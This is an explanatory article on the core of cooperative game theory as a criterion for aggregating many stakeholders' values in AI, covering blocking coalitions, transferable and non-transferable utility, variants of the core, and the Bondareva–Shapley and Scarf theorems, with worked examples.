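# Coalitional stability as a criterion for aggregating many stakeholders' values in AI

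## The question: could a group of stakeholders do better on its own?

A joint decision is coalitionally stable if no group of the people concerned could, by acting on its own, get something that every member of the group likes better. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve when their members make binding agreements. Game theorists call the set of stable outcomes the core. Researchers have recently begun to apply coalitional stability to artificial intelligence, because a single AI system often has to act for many people or organisations (its stakeholders) who want different things from it.

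In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) study language models that use several people's opinions on an issue to write one consensus statement. Any statement will suit some participants better than others. The model could maximize the average result or the result for the least satisfied participant. Blair and Larson also use another standard, under which no coalition (a group of participants of any size) should be able to use its proportional influence over the text to get a result that its members prefer.

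### Ten residents and three letters

Suppose ten residents of a street ask a language model to write one letter to the town council for all of them. Six want the council to close the street to cars (option A), and four want it to stay open (option B). A compromise would close it only at weekends (option C). The residents value a letter asking for each option as follows.

| Letter | Each of the six | Each of the four | Total |
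|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 5.5 |

These numbers are utilities, which measure how much a person values an outcome. Each resident's favourite letter counts as 1 and their least liked as 0. The 0.55 means a resident would be as content with C for certain as with a lottery that gave a 55 percent chance of their favourite and a 45 percent chance of their least liked.

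Adding up a column of such numbers requires assuming that the step from 0 to 1 matters equally to everyone. On that assumption, A has the highest total, though it leaves four people with nothing. A rule that puts the worst-off resident first picks C. The stability test needs no totals in a case like this, since each member of a coalition only compares two outcomes on their own scale. It does need information about what the four, the six or any other group among the ten could do without the rest.

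### From one person to everyone, and the groups between

This test falls between two older, more familiar ones. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Letters A, B and C are all efficient. A coin toss between A and B is not, because it gives each resident 0.5 in expectation and all ten would rather have C. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends Pareto efficiency as a way of thinking about competing human preferences in AI. Pareto efficiency rules out wasteful choices, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between the six and the four.

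The other test, individual rationality, requires that everyone get at least their fallback, which is what they would get without an agreement. If no agreement means that no letter is sent, and everyone values that outcome at 0, all three letters pass. If each resident could instead get 0.3 by writing to the council alone, only C would pass, because A would give the four less than 0.3 and B would give the six less than 0.3.

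Individual rationality thus protects coalitions of one, and Pareto efficiency protects the coalition of all ten, called the grand coalition. Ten people can form 1,023 coalitions, so these two older tests do not cover the other 1,012. The core protects those as well. A coalition *blocks* an outcome if it could secure another one that every member strictly prefers, and the core is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition blocks.

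There is a second version of blocking in circulation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, describes the strict version as the most common one. It adds that a weaker requirement is sometimes reasonable: some members gain and none loses. Blair and Larson use the weaker requirement. It makes objecting easier, so fewer outcomes can survive. (It also matches Pareto efficiency exactly. Under the strict version the grand coalition can only object when all ten would gain.)

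Bargaining theory also starts from fallbacks, but it has traditionally given them only to individuals. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) adds outside options for groups. Its solution maximises the product of everyone's gains, each measured from that person's own fallback, as the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining in general. A coalition's outside options limit which agreements the parties can reach, but are not subtracted from anyone's gain.

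### Whether benefits can change hands

The simplest version of the theory assumes transferable utility (TU), which means that members of a coalition can pass benefit to one another one for one, as with money. A single number then describes each coalition, the total it can secure, and its members may divide that total however they like. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın, 2026) gives the example of municipalities that pool their infrastructure budgets and share the resulting value. Cash alone does not guarantee TU, because the same sum can matter much more to a poor member than to a rich one.

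Without such payments, utility is non-transferable (NTU). The theory then describes a coalition by the whole set of benefit combinations it can secure for its members, rather than by a single number. The encyclopedia article *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) treats NTU as the general case and TU as a special one.

Whether utility can be transferred makes a large difference for the ten residents. If it can, the six could choose letter A and give up 0.4 each, for a total of 2.4, which is enough to give each of the four 0.6. Everybody would then have 0.6, more than the 0.55 from the compromise, C, so C would no longer be efficient. If utility can't be transferred, A leaves the four with 0, and they have no reason to favor it.

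Cooperative game theory covers both transferable and non-transferable utility (NTU), and an AI's choice of conduct usually belongs with the NTU case. A resident who is delighted with the letter cannot pass on part of that delight to a neighbour. Stakeholders also have to live with what a chatbot will discuss and which side of a dispute its answers favour. Money could in principle make up for some of this, and companies that share an AI agent under a contract may well settle their differences by paying one another. But where people disagree about values, offering payment may be inappropriate. The Academy mentions organ donation, where many people find payments repugnant, and the American placement system for new doctors, where wages are fixed before the matching starts.

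TU games are nevertheless the easiest place to see how the test can fail. Suppose three players can earn 12 together, any two of them can earn 10 without the third, and a player alone earns nothing. Call their shares x₁, x₂ and x₃. To keep every pair from leaving, the shares have to satisfy

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10,  x₁ + x₃ ≥ 10,  x₂ + x₃ ≥ 10.

Each player appears in two of the three conditions, so adding the conditions gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 30. The three shares must therefore total at least 15. There are only 12 to divide, so the core is empty.

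If the three players split the total equally, each gets 4, but two of them can leave and take 5 each. The third, left with nothing, can then offer one of them 6 and keep 4. The player who is now excluded can make a counter-offer, and no division ends this cycle. Yet the three produce the most by working together, since 12 is more than any pair can earn.

With 15 to divide, only an equal division of 5 each would be stable. With more than 15, there would be a range of stable divisions. The Academy's example has the same structure and shows how wide that range can be. Mary, a senior partner, and two juniors, Peter and Paul, earn 135 together. Alone, Mary could earn 50 and each junior 10. Mary and one junior could earn 90, and the two juniors could earn 25. Stable divisions give Mary anything from 50 to 110. If the three earned only 101 together, no division would be stable, because the amounts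 the three possible pairs could earn add up to 205, and the partnership would need at least half of that, 102.5, to satisfy every pair.

### Where the idea comes from

The economist Francis Edgeworth described this idea in *Mathematical Psychics* in 1881. In one example, Robinson Crusoe bargains with Friday over wages and labour. A contract is a "settlement" if the two would not both agree to change it, which economists now call Pareto efficiency. The example also includes a fallback, the point at which Friday is no better off than without any contract. A "final settlement" is one that nobody can upset by making a new contract, with the same people or with others, within the field of competition.

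With only two traders, there are usually many possible final settlements, and Edgeworth saw the resulting deadlock as the characteristic evil of such bargaining. The HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract*, a guide to Edgeworth's theory, adds a third trader, Quixote, to the island where Crusoe and Friday trade. Quixote and Friday can then turn down Crusoe's proposal and trade with each other. In Edgeworth's scheme, however, nobody can reject an offer merely in the hope of a higher one. Blocking in the modern theory works the same way, so a coalition's complaint counts only if the coalition could secure something better.

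Game theorists returned to the idea in the 1950s. Credit for the modern definition of the core commonly goes to Lloyd Shapley and Donald Gillies, as in the American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007*. But Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley alone gave the first definition, in 1955. Aumann (1961), in *The core of a cooperative game without side payments*, studied the case that matters most for AI, where members of a group cannot transfer payoffs to one another.

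The next problem was to find out when the core is non-empty. For TU games, Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 independently found the exact condition. Also in 1967, Herbert Scarf proved that an NTU game has a non-empty core if it is balanced, meaning roughly that everyone together can match any suitably weighted mix of what the separate coalitions could do. The game with 10 and 12 is not balanced, because giving each pair half weight yields a total of 15, which is more than the 12 available to everyone together. Shapley later gave a new proof of Scarf's theorem in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*.

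Researchers began applying this idea to AI only recently. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers who train models on human judgments should learn from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Their paper is mostly about voting rules, but it also considers a group that an existing AI serves badly and that might pool its resources to build its own. For this case, they refer readers to cooperative game theory. Blair and Larson then gave the core a precise meaning for a language model and a method for producing text that meets it. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) does something similar for a group that shares a choice among options, where a coalition controls a share of the probability proportional to its size.

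Other AI papers use the word "core" for a different problem. In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the players are AI agents or the companies that run them, and the core concerns how a team divides the value it produces. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes membership in the core as the stability condition for a federation of agents with independent owners. If one party owns all the agents, the paper treats the core only as a diagnostic, because no agent can take its work elsewhere. In the residents' case, the players are the people whose values are at stake, and the model that writes their letter is not a player.

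### What the test depends on

Which letters are in the core depends on what a coalition can secure by itself. If the council reads only letters that all ten residents have approved, no smaller group can get anything by itself, and A, B and C are all in the core. If any majority may write on behalf of the street, the six can insist on A, and A is the only letter in the core. If the six and the four could each send their own letter with full effect, the four would block A, the six would block B, and either group would block C. The residents and their utilities are the same in all three cases, so anyone who applies the test to an AI has to say which of these powers the stakeholders have, or ought to have.

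Sometimes every possible outcome is blocked, as when the three players divide 12. This can also happen without money, when majority voting produces a Condorcet cycle in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. An AI system still has to do something in such a case, even if only to refuse, and the core does not specify what.

Finally, a defender of the test has to explain why being unblocked should count in an outcome's favour. Serrano presents the core mainly as a prediction that people who can freely form groups will abandon any agreement that a group can improve on. The Academy cites laboratory experiments from 1976 in which the subjects' agreements supported that prediction. But many of the people an AI affects cannot leave, so the prediction barely applies to them. The defender would have to argue that an AI should respect departures that will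 never happen. The defender also has to address bargaining power. Mary receives at least 50 in every stable division because she could earn 50 elsewhere, while Peter is guaranteed only 10 because that is all he could earn elsewhere. Those alternatives may predict well how the partners will settle, but they are a weak reason to think that Mary deserves more.

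## What a coalition can secure without the others

Game theorists write V(S) for the set of utility combinations that a coalition S can secure without help from anyone outside it. Each combination gives one number for each member of S. N is the set of all players, so V(N) is the set of combinations that the grand coalition can secure.

In the game where any two of three players can earn 10, V({1, 2}) consists of all pairs (x₁, x₂) with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10. Its edge is a straight line because the two players can pay each other. The ten residents can't pay each other, and their V(N) has a less regular shape that starts from three separate points, one for each letter.

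### The formal definition of the core

An NTU game is a set of players together with a set V(S) for every coalition. These sets have to satisfy a few conditions, and Bhattacharya (2022), in *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form*, lists the usual ones:

- V(S) is not empty, and it does not contain every conceivable combination.
- V(S) is closed, which means that it includes its own boundary. If a coalition can get as close as it likes to 1 for each member, it can also get exactly 1 for each.
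- V(S) allows free disposal. A coalition that can secure some combination can also secure any other that gives no member more.
- V(S) is bounded above where it matters. Among the combinations that give every member at least what they could get alone, nobody's utility can grow without limit.

No coalition wants to throw benefits away, but free disposal is a convenient assumption because it fills in the region below the best combinations, so that only the upper edge of V(S) matters. The last condition is qualified because of sets like x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, which includes 1,010 for one player and −1,000 for the other, a split the second player would never accept. *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (2026) sets each player's solo payoff to zero and points out that negative payoffs then have no effect on the core. A coalition that objects to an outcome in which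 nobody has less than zero must offer each of its members more than zero.

In 1961, Aumann also required that separate coalitions that join forces still be able to do whatever they could do apart, and that V(S) be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its points. Lotteries make V(S) convex, since a coalition that can secure either of two results can also choose between them at random.

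With these sets in hand, the core has a short definition. A combination x in V(N) is in the core if there is no coalition S and no combination y in V(S) such that

yᵢ > xᵢ for every member i of S.

*On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) states the same condition geometrically. S can block x if the part of x that belongs to its members lies in the interior of V(S), because all of them can then gain at once. If that part lies on the boundary of V(S) or outside it, S cannot block. Aumann expressed the same idea in words, requiring that the members all prefer y and that their preference be "not idle", in that they can achieve y.

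### When one member of a coalition gains nothing

The inequality above is strict for every member. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023), which studies the core for software agents with their own goals, gives a small game that shows how much this matters. Player 1 alone chooses between "up" and "down" and is equally content with either. Player 2 wants up and player 3 wants down.

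Under strict blocking, both up and down are in the core, because nobody can change the result without player 1, who has nothing to gain. Under weak blocking, which requires only that one member gains and none loses, players 1 and 3 block up, players 1 and 2 block down, and the core is empty.

Payments would remove the difference between weak and strict objections. If player 3 could give player 1 a little money for choosing down, both would gain strictly. Under a general condition called non-levelness, every weak objection can become strict in this way. Bhattacharya objects that many studies of NTU games assume this condition and so allow some of the transferability that these games are supposed to exclude. When stakeholders disagree about what an AI should do and can't compensate one another, the choice between the two versions matters.

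The names are easy to confuse. *Stable allocations in discrete exchange economies* (2022) calls the core under strict blocking the "weak core", since its requirements are weaker. Weak blocking gives a smaller set, which some authors call the strict core.

### What the outsiders do

V(S) often depends on what people outside S do. If some of the residents write their own letter, its effect on the council may depend on what the others write. Two companies that leave a joint project may do well or badly depending on whether the rest start competing with them. Economists call such effects externalities, and Gutierrez and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted definition of the core for games that have them. To say what S can secure, one has to assume something about how everyone else will behave.

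Aumann's 1961 paper defines what a coalition can secure in two cautious ways. In the first, the coalition commits before the outsiders do, so it must have a joint plan that gives each member i at least xᵢ whatever the outsiders do. If V(S) contains only the combinations that pass this test, the resulting core is the alpha-core. In the second, the outsiders commit first, so the coalition only needs a reply to each thing they might do that gives each member i at least xᵢ, and the reply may differ from case to case. Defining V(S) by this test gives the beta-core.

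Aumann gives an example in which it matters. Players 1 and 2 form a coalition and choose a row of the table below, while player 3, the outsider, chooses a column. The entries are the payoffs to players 1 and 2.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

The coalition can secure 0 for each member if it knows player 3's choice, by playing bottom against left and top against right. If it has to commit first, top exposes player 2 to a loss of 1, and bottom exposes player 1 to the same loss. Randomising doesn't help. If the coalition plays top with probability p and player 3 plays left with probability q, player 1 expects p + q − 1 and player 2 expects the negative of that. Both get 0 only when p = 1 − q, and no single p satisfies this for every q. The coalition can therefore secure (0, 0) in the beta sense but not in the alpha sense.

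A coalition can do at least as well when it replies as when it commits, so it has at least as many objections. The beta-core is therefore never larger than the alpha-core, and it may be smaller. Aumann's example requires a third player because the two definitions coincide when there are only two. It also depends on the players being unable to pay each other. The coalition's total is 0 in every cell, so with payments players 1 and 2 could guarantee themselves 0 each without knowing anything about player 3.

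Both of these definitions let the outsiders do their worst, even at their own expense. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, wanted a version without threats. The setting is an unusual one. Treutlein asks how agents in distant parts of a very large universe, who cannot communicate and have different values, might settle on a compromise that each has reason to follow. Each agent's utility is simply a sum of what every agent's action contributes to it, a property called additive separability. This makes it possible to write down in advance what each outsider j will contribute to each player i if a coalition leaves j out. Call that number A_{j,i}. A coalition P can then secure x if its members can choose contributions y_{j,i} to one another such that, for every member i,

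xᵢ ≤ (sum of y_{j,i} over j in P) + (sum of A_{j,i} over j outside P).

The resulting core is the A-core. The numbers A can represent outsiders who pursue their own interests, or outsiders who make the best deals they can among themselves. For one choice of the second kind, Treutlein proves that the A-core is never empty. Every A-core lies inside the alpha-core, because a coalition that can secure something against the worst response can secure it against any other response.

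### Two players who would leave a bargain

Treutlein uses a three-player example to show that an attractive compromise can fail the test even when nobody threatens anybody. Each player can choose one of three options or a mixture of them. The table shows what each option contributes to players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
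| Player 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

If all three look after themselves, they fall back on option 1 and get 3 each. Players 1 and 2 can do a lot for each other and for player 3, who can do very little for them.

Nash's bargaining solution picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the fallback. Player 3 does best to stay with option 1, since helping the others would lower its own payoff by 3 and raise each of theirs by only half a unit. If players 1 and 2 each put weight p on option 3 and the rest on option 2, the payoffs are 5 − p for each of them and 3 + 4p for player 3. The product of the gains is (2 − p)² × 4p, which is largest when p is two-thirds, giving payoffs of roughly (4.33, 4.33, 5.67).

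Players 1 and 2 can both do better than the Nash solution. If they take option 2, they get 5 each, and player 3 can't reduce that. They could also secure other combinations, such as 5.5 for one and 2.5 for the other, but 5 each is enough to block the Nash solution. Treutlein reports that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard bargaining rule, fails in the same way.

The outcome (5, 5, 3), in which players 1 and 2 take option 2 and player 3 takes option 1, is unblocked. To see why, go through the coalitions:

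- A single player can secure only 3.
- Players 1 and 2 can contribute at most 10 to themselves in total, so they can't both have more than 5.
- In a pair with player 3, player 1 or player 2 could get at most 3.5.
- All three together can't improve on it either. When player 3 moves fully to helping, the others gain 0.5 each and it loses 3. To repay it, players 1 and 2 would have to shift towards option 3, and a full shift by one of them brings player 3 only 2 while costing players 1 and 2 the same 0.5 each.

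By the same arithmetic, player 3 gets exactly 3 in every unblocked outcome. To give it more, players 1 and 2 would have to put so much weight on option 3 that both would do better without player 3. Player 3 therefore gains nothing in the core, whereas Nash bargaining gives it the largest gain, 2.67, even though it has the least to offer.

All of this holds even if outsiders are self-interested rather than hostile. The worst any player can do to the other two is contribute nothing to them, and a self-interested player already does that by choosing option 1. In this game, the alpha-core is therefore the same as the A-core with self-interested outsiders.

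### Which response to assume

In other games the choice between the alpha-core and the beta-core matters, and specialists disagree about it. Aumann thought the beta-core might prove more significant because of its connection to repeated games. He showed that when the same group plays the same game endlessly, the payoffs of arrangements that no coalition wants to leave in the long run coincide with the beta-core of the single game. Gutierrez and colleagues, however, find the beta-core less natural than the alpha-core.

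The beta-core is usually criticized for not explaining why outsiders would hurt themselves to punish a coalition that leaves. Ali and Liu (2020), in *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games*, accept this criticism for a single encounter but argue that when people meet repeatedly, the group can reward those who carry out a punishment. In their model, a coalition can act together today but can't commit to what it will do in the future. If everyone can observe everything, patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each *individual* more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that person. Coalitions add no further constraint, because the group can deter a coalition by singling out one member for punishment. But if coalitions can make secret side payments, they can compensate whichever member is punished, and only outcomes in the beta-core can be sustained. Gavan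 (2025), in *Negotiated Binding Agreements*, derives a narrower version of the beta-core from a model in which players make and confirm proposals and coalitions can change their negotiating strategies together.

Gutierrez and colleagues also study an intermediate assumption, under which a departing coalition may ignore any response that would leave the outsiders worse off than before the departure. This makes it easier to object than in the alpha-core, where even self-destructive responses count. *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi, 2024) surveys several more for games with payments. The outsiders may split up and each do the best they can alone (the gamma-core), or stay together and maximise their joint payoff (the delta-core). The departing coalition may also move first, with the outsiders adjusting to whatever it does (the lambda-core).

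An optimistic assumption about how others will respond can make the core empty. In one of Chakrabarti and colleagues' examples, two players pick numbers a₁ and a₂ between 0 and 1. Player 1 receives (1 − a₁ − 2a₂)a₁, and player 2 receives (1 − a₂ − 2a₁)a₂. The most they can earn together is ¼, when one picks ½ and the other picks 0. If each reasons as though they would move first, each can pick ½, expect the other to respond with 0, and so claim the whole ¼. They can't both have it, so the core is empty. Under the alpha assumption, with the same payoff functions, each has to allow for the other picking 1, so each can secure only 0. The core then contains every division of the ¼ that gives neither player a negative amount.

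The core also differs from some related concepts in what it assumes about outsiders. In a Nash equilibrium, no single player can gain by changing course while everyone else carries on as before, but several players might still gain by changing together. Gutierrez and colleagues describe two players who share a goal that needs effort from both. Doing nothing is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can achieve the goal alone, but it is not in the core, because the pair would block it. Strong equilibrium, another of Aumann's ideas, extends the requirement to coalitions but still assumes that outsiders don't react.

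Hedonic games differ in a more basic way, because their outcome is a division of everyone into groups. Each person cares only about who else is in their group, as when students choose roommates. On the street, one letter goes to the council and all ten residents have to live with it, so the outcome is not a division into groups.

### Three ways to assign power on the street

We can now define the sets V(S) for the residents. In each case, the utilities stay as they were, and all ten residents together can choose any letter. The cases differ only in how much power the smaller coalitions have.

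If any majority may decide, the six can secure 1 each and the four cannot secure anything, so A is still the only letter in the core.

If the letter needs all ten signatures and sending no letter is worth 0 to everyone, no smaller coalition can secure more than 0. All three letters are also in the core again. This remains true if lotteries are allowed. The probabilities of A and B in a mix must add up to 1, so the mix can't give both groups more than 0.55.

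The remaining assignment gives each resident control over a tenth of the probability with which the model chooses a letter. A coalition of k people controls k tenths, and for now it counts the rest as worth nothing. The four can put their 40 percent on B and expect 0.4 each, so they block A, which gives them 0. The six can put their 60 percent on A and expect 0.6 each, so they block B, which gives them 0, and C, which gives them 0.55. Every letter is therefore blocked, but some lotteries over the letters are not.

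| Who controls what | The six can secure | The four can secure | Letters in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any majority decides | 1 each | 0 each | A |
| All ten must agree | 0 each | 0 each | A, B and C |
| Each resident controls a tenth | 0.6 each | 0.4 each | None |

The proportional rule assumes that the probability a coalition doesn't control is worth nothing to it. That is accurate for the six if the four spend their share on B, though it may understate what five of the six can expect. The five control half the probability and can secure 0.5 each, which isn't enough to block C. But if everyone outside their coalition also backs their own favourite, the sixth supporter of A adds another tenth, and the five can expect 0.6 each. A single supporter of A who expected all nine others to back their own favourites could block C alone.

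The council's rules could in fact make the majority case or the unanimity case true, and V(S) would then describe power. No resident can take a tenth of a letter, so in the tenths case someone has to decide that each resident is entitled to a tenth of the influence and design the model accordingly. Most people whose values an AI is meant to consider have no power to act without the AI, so for them V(S) will usually have to describe an entitlement of this kind.

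Whoever assigns the sets has a lot of control over which outcomes pass the test. Bhattacharya lists as a property of the core that shrinking what smaller coalitions can secure, while leaving V(N) alone, never removes an outcome from the core and may add some. In the extreme case, where smaller coalitions can secure only their members' fallbacks, the core contains every efficient outcome that gives each person at least their fallback, including a letter that leaves four of the ten residents with nothing. A developer could truthfully report that this letter passes the test, but readers would learn very little from that unless the developer also stated what the four could have done about it.

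## Why every outcome may be blocked

Suppose three organisations share one AI system and have to choose policy X, Y or Z for it. Any two organisations can impose a policy on the third. The table gives each organisation's utility for each policy.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Organisation 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Organisation 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Organisations 1 and 2 both prefer Y to Z, so they block Z. Organisations 2 and 3 both prefer Z to X, so they block X. Organisations 1 and 3 both prefer X to Y, so they block Y. With every policy blocked, the core is empty. This is the Condorcet cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

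In *Stable outcomes in simple cooperative games*, Demange (2024) attributes the instability to both the power of the coalitions and the pattern of preferences, and changing either can remove it. If all three organisations had to agree, no pair could block anything. If any two could still decide but organisation 3 ranked Y above X, Y would beat both of the other policies and so be in the core.

Choosing at random doesn't help here. An equal chance of each policy gives every organisation 0.5 in expectation. But organisations 1 and 2 could agree on a 25% chance of X and a 75% chance of Y, which gives them 0.625 and 0.75.

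### Spreading each player over several coalitions

Checking every coalition by hand is easy with three players. For larger games, a general test compares what everyone can do together with what the separate coalitions could do if the players divided their time among them.

Suppose three players each have one day to work, and each pair works together for half a day. Each player belongs to two pairs, so each player's day is full. A pair's weight is the fraction of a day it works together, which here is one half. Game theorists call a family of coalitions balanced if the coalitions can be given nonnegative weights such that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions that include that player add up to 1.

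Any division of the players into separate groups is balanced, with a weight of 1 for each group, which is why Shapley describes balanced families as generalised partitions. The pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} alone are not balanced. Player 1 appears only in the first pair and player 3 only in the second, so both pairs would need a weight of 1, and the weights of the pairs containing player 2 would then add up to 2 instead of 1.

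For games with transferable utility, write v(S) for the total that coalition S can secure and w(S) for its weight. According to the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the core is non-empty if and only if

v(N) ≥ the sum of w(S) × v(S)

for every balanced family and its weights. The whole group must be able to produce at least as much in a day as its members could by dividing the day among the smaller coalitions.

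One direction of the proof takes only a few lines, and Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, sets it out. Suppose the core contains a division that gives each player i an amount xᵢ. Every coalition S then gets at least v(S), since it would otherwise leave:

(sum of xᵢ over the members of S) ≥ v(S).

Multiplying this inequality by w(S) and summing over the whole family gives the weighted sum of the v(S) on the right. On the left, each xᵢ appears once for every coalition that includes player i, multiplied by that coalition's weight. Those weights add up to 1, so the left side is the sum of all the xᵢ, which can't exceed v(N). A game with a non-empty core therefore satisfies the condition. The same calculation with weights of one half shows why three players whose pairs can each earn 10 need at least 15 between them.

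The other direction, that every balanced game has a non-empty core, is harder to prove. Ray supposes that some balanced game has an empty core and uses a plane in the space of all games to separate it from the games with non-empty cores. The plane's coefficients are balanced weights for which the game fails the inequality, which contradicts the assumption that the game is balanced.

The core can be empty even when groups never lose by merging. One family that Shapley uses as an illustration has four players and the coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, with weights of one third for each pair and two thirds for the trio. Suppose each of these pairs earns 6, the trio earns 9, and all four players together earn 10. Any three players that include player 1 also earn 6, and all other coalitions earn nothing. No two separate groups could then earn more apart than together, but the weighted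 sum is 3 × ⅓ × 6 + ⅔ × 9 = 12, which exceeds 10, so the core is empty. If all four earned 12 together, giving each player 3 would be stable.

The test requires only finitely many checks, even though a family can have infinitely many sets of weights. We need to check only the balanced families that contain no smaller balanced family, and each of these has only one set of weights.

Ray derives a simpler test for games in which only a coalition's size matters. The core is non-empty exactly when no smaller coalition can earn more per head than the whole group. If any six of the ten residents could take a fixed sum of money and divide it among themselves, they would average a sixth of it each. Sharing it among all ten gives an average of a tenth, so some coalition of six can always do better, and the core is empty.

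### Scarf's theorem

Without payments, there are no totals to compare, so Scarf's 1967 theorem uses combinations of utilities, with one number for each player. A game is balanced if all the players together can secure a combination x whenever every coalition in some balanced family can secure for its members what x gives them. Scarf proved that every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core.

The Condorcet case violates this condition. Organisations 1 and 2 can secure two thirds each by choosing X with probability one third and Y with probability two thirds. By symmetry, the other two pairs can do the same with their own lotteries. The three pairs are a balanced family, so in a balanced game all three organisations could get two thirds each at once, for a total of 2. But X, Y and Z each give a total of 1.5, and so does every lottery over them.

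A game can fail the condition and still have a non-empty core. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core* (Predtetchinski and Herings, 2004) discusses a counterexample by Louis Billera. Three players together can secure at most 1 for player 1, 1 for player 2 and 0 for player 3. Players 1 and 2 on their own can divide a total of 2 however they like. No other coalition can give any member more than 0.

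The combination (1, 1, 0) is in the core, because players 1 and 2 can't both get more than 1. But the game is not balanced. Players 1 and 2 could secure (2, 0), and player 3 could secure 0 alone. These two coalitions partition the players, so balancedness would require that all three together could secure (2, 0, 0), which they can't. The condition fails because of a split that player 2 would never accept in place of (1, 1, 0). Predtetchinski and Herings found a necessary and sufficient condition by letting each player's weight within a coalition depend on the combination being considered.

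The Condorcet case therefore needs a direct argument. Pairs block X, Y and Z themselves. Any other lottery gives the three organisations expected utilities x₁, x₂ and x₃. Organisations 1 and 2 can secure any combination on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 between the results of X and Y, so they block the lottery unless 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2. The other pairs block it unless 2x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 and 2x₃ + x₁ ≥ 2. Adding the three conditions gives 3(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 6, so an unblocked lottery would need utilities totalling at least 2. The total is always 1.5, so the core is empty even with lotteries.

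Scarf's own proof approximates the game by simpler ones, in which each coalition has finitely many best combinations, and follows a path of calculations to a point in the core. Shapley and Vohra (1991), in *On Kakutani's fixed point theorem, the K-K-M-S theorem and the core*, give a shorter proof. Its idea is as follows:

- Collect all the combinations that at least one coalition can secure for its own members, and look at the outer edge of this collection. No coalition can improve on a combination on the edge, because the combination would then lie inside the collection.
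- A combination on the edge may still be out of reach for the group as a whole. A coalition that can secure its own members' part of it may have nothing to offer anyone else.
- For each combination on the edge, list the coalitions that can secure their part. If some players have too much weight in these coalitions, move along the edge to raise those players' utilities relative to the others'. This makes the coalitions that include them harder to satisfy.
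- Kakutani's fixed point theorem guarantees that this adjustment comes to rest somewhere. At the resting point, every player has equal weight, so the listed coalitions include a balanced family.

If the game is balanced, the whole group can secure the combination at the resting point. No coalition can improve on that combination, so it is in the core.

Shapley uses a market to show where balancedness comes from. Each trader would end up with a certain bundle of goods in each coalition. Each trader could instead receive the weighted average of those bundles. There are enough goods for this because the weights on each trader's initial holding add up to 1. Shapley assumes that people find an average of several bundles at least as good as the worst of them, so everyone does at least as well as the combination x requires. The argument depends on being able to divide the goods, so it would fail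 if the traders were exchanging houses, which can't usefully be split.

### When contributions add up

Treutlein applies Scarf's theorem to additively separable games, in which each player's payoff is the sum of the players' contributions to it. Treutlein defines A_{i,j}, the contribution player j can expect from an outsider i, as the least i would contribute under any efficient arrangement in any coalition i might join. This assumes that outsiders may make whatever deals suit them but won't hurt themselves to punish others.

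With this choice, the core is never empty. The proof divides each player's effort as Shapley's market divides goods. Suppose each coalition in a balanced family has a plan that secures x for its members. When all the players act together, each player follows the weighted average of the plans of the coalitions they belong to.

Player j still gets at least xⱼ. The coalitions that include j provide all of it except the part they expected from outsiders. For each other player i, this missing part is A_{i,j} times the total weight of the coalitions that include j but not i. The coalitions that include i but not j make up for it, since i contributes at least A_{i,j} to j there too. These two groups of coalitions have the same total weight, because the weights of the coalitions that include i add up to 1, as do the weights of those that include j. The game is therefore balanced, and Scarf's theorem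 applies. It follows that the alpha-core, in which a departing coalition has to allow for the outsiders' worst response, isn't empty either.

The result depends on what the outsiders do. Treutlein shows this with another three-player game, where the entries again show what each option contributes to players 1, 2 and 3.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
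| Player 2 | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If each player acts only for themselves, all three choose option 1 and the result is (5, 5, 15). Player 3 benefits from the others' separate projects. Players 1 and 2 also share a goal, and if they pursue it by choosing option 2, they get 8 each and player 3 gets 5.

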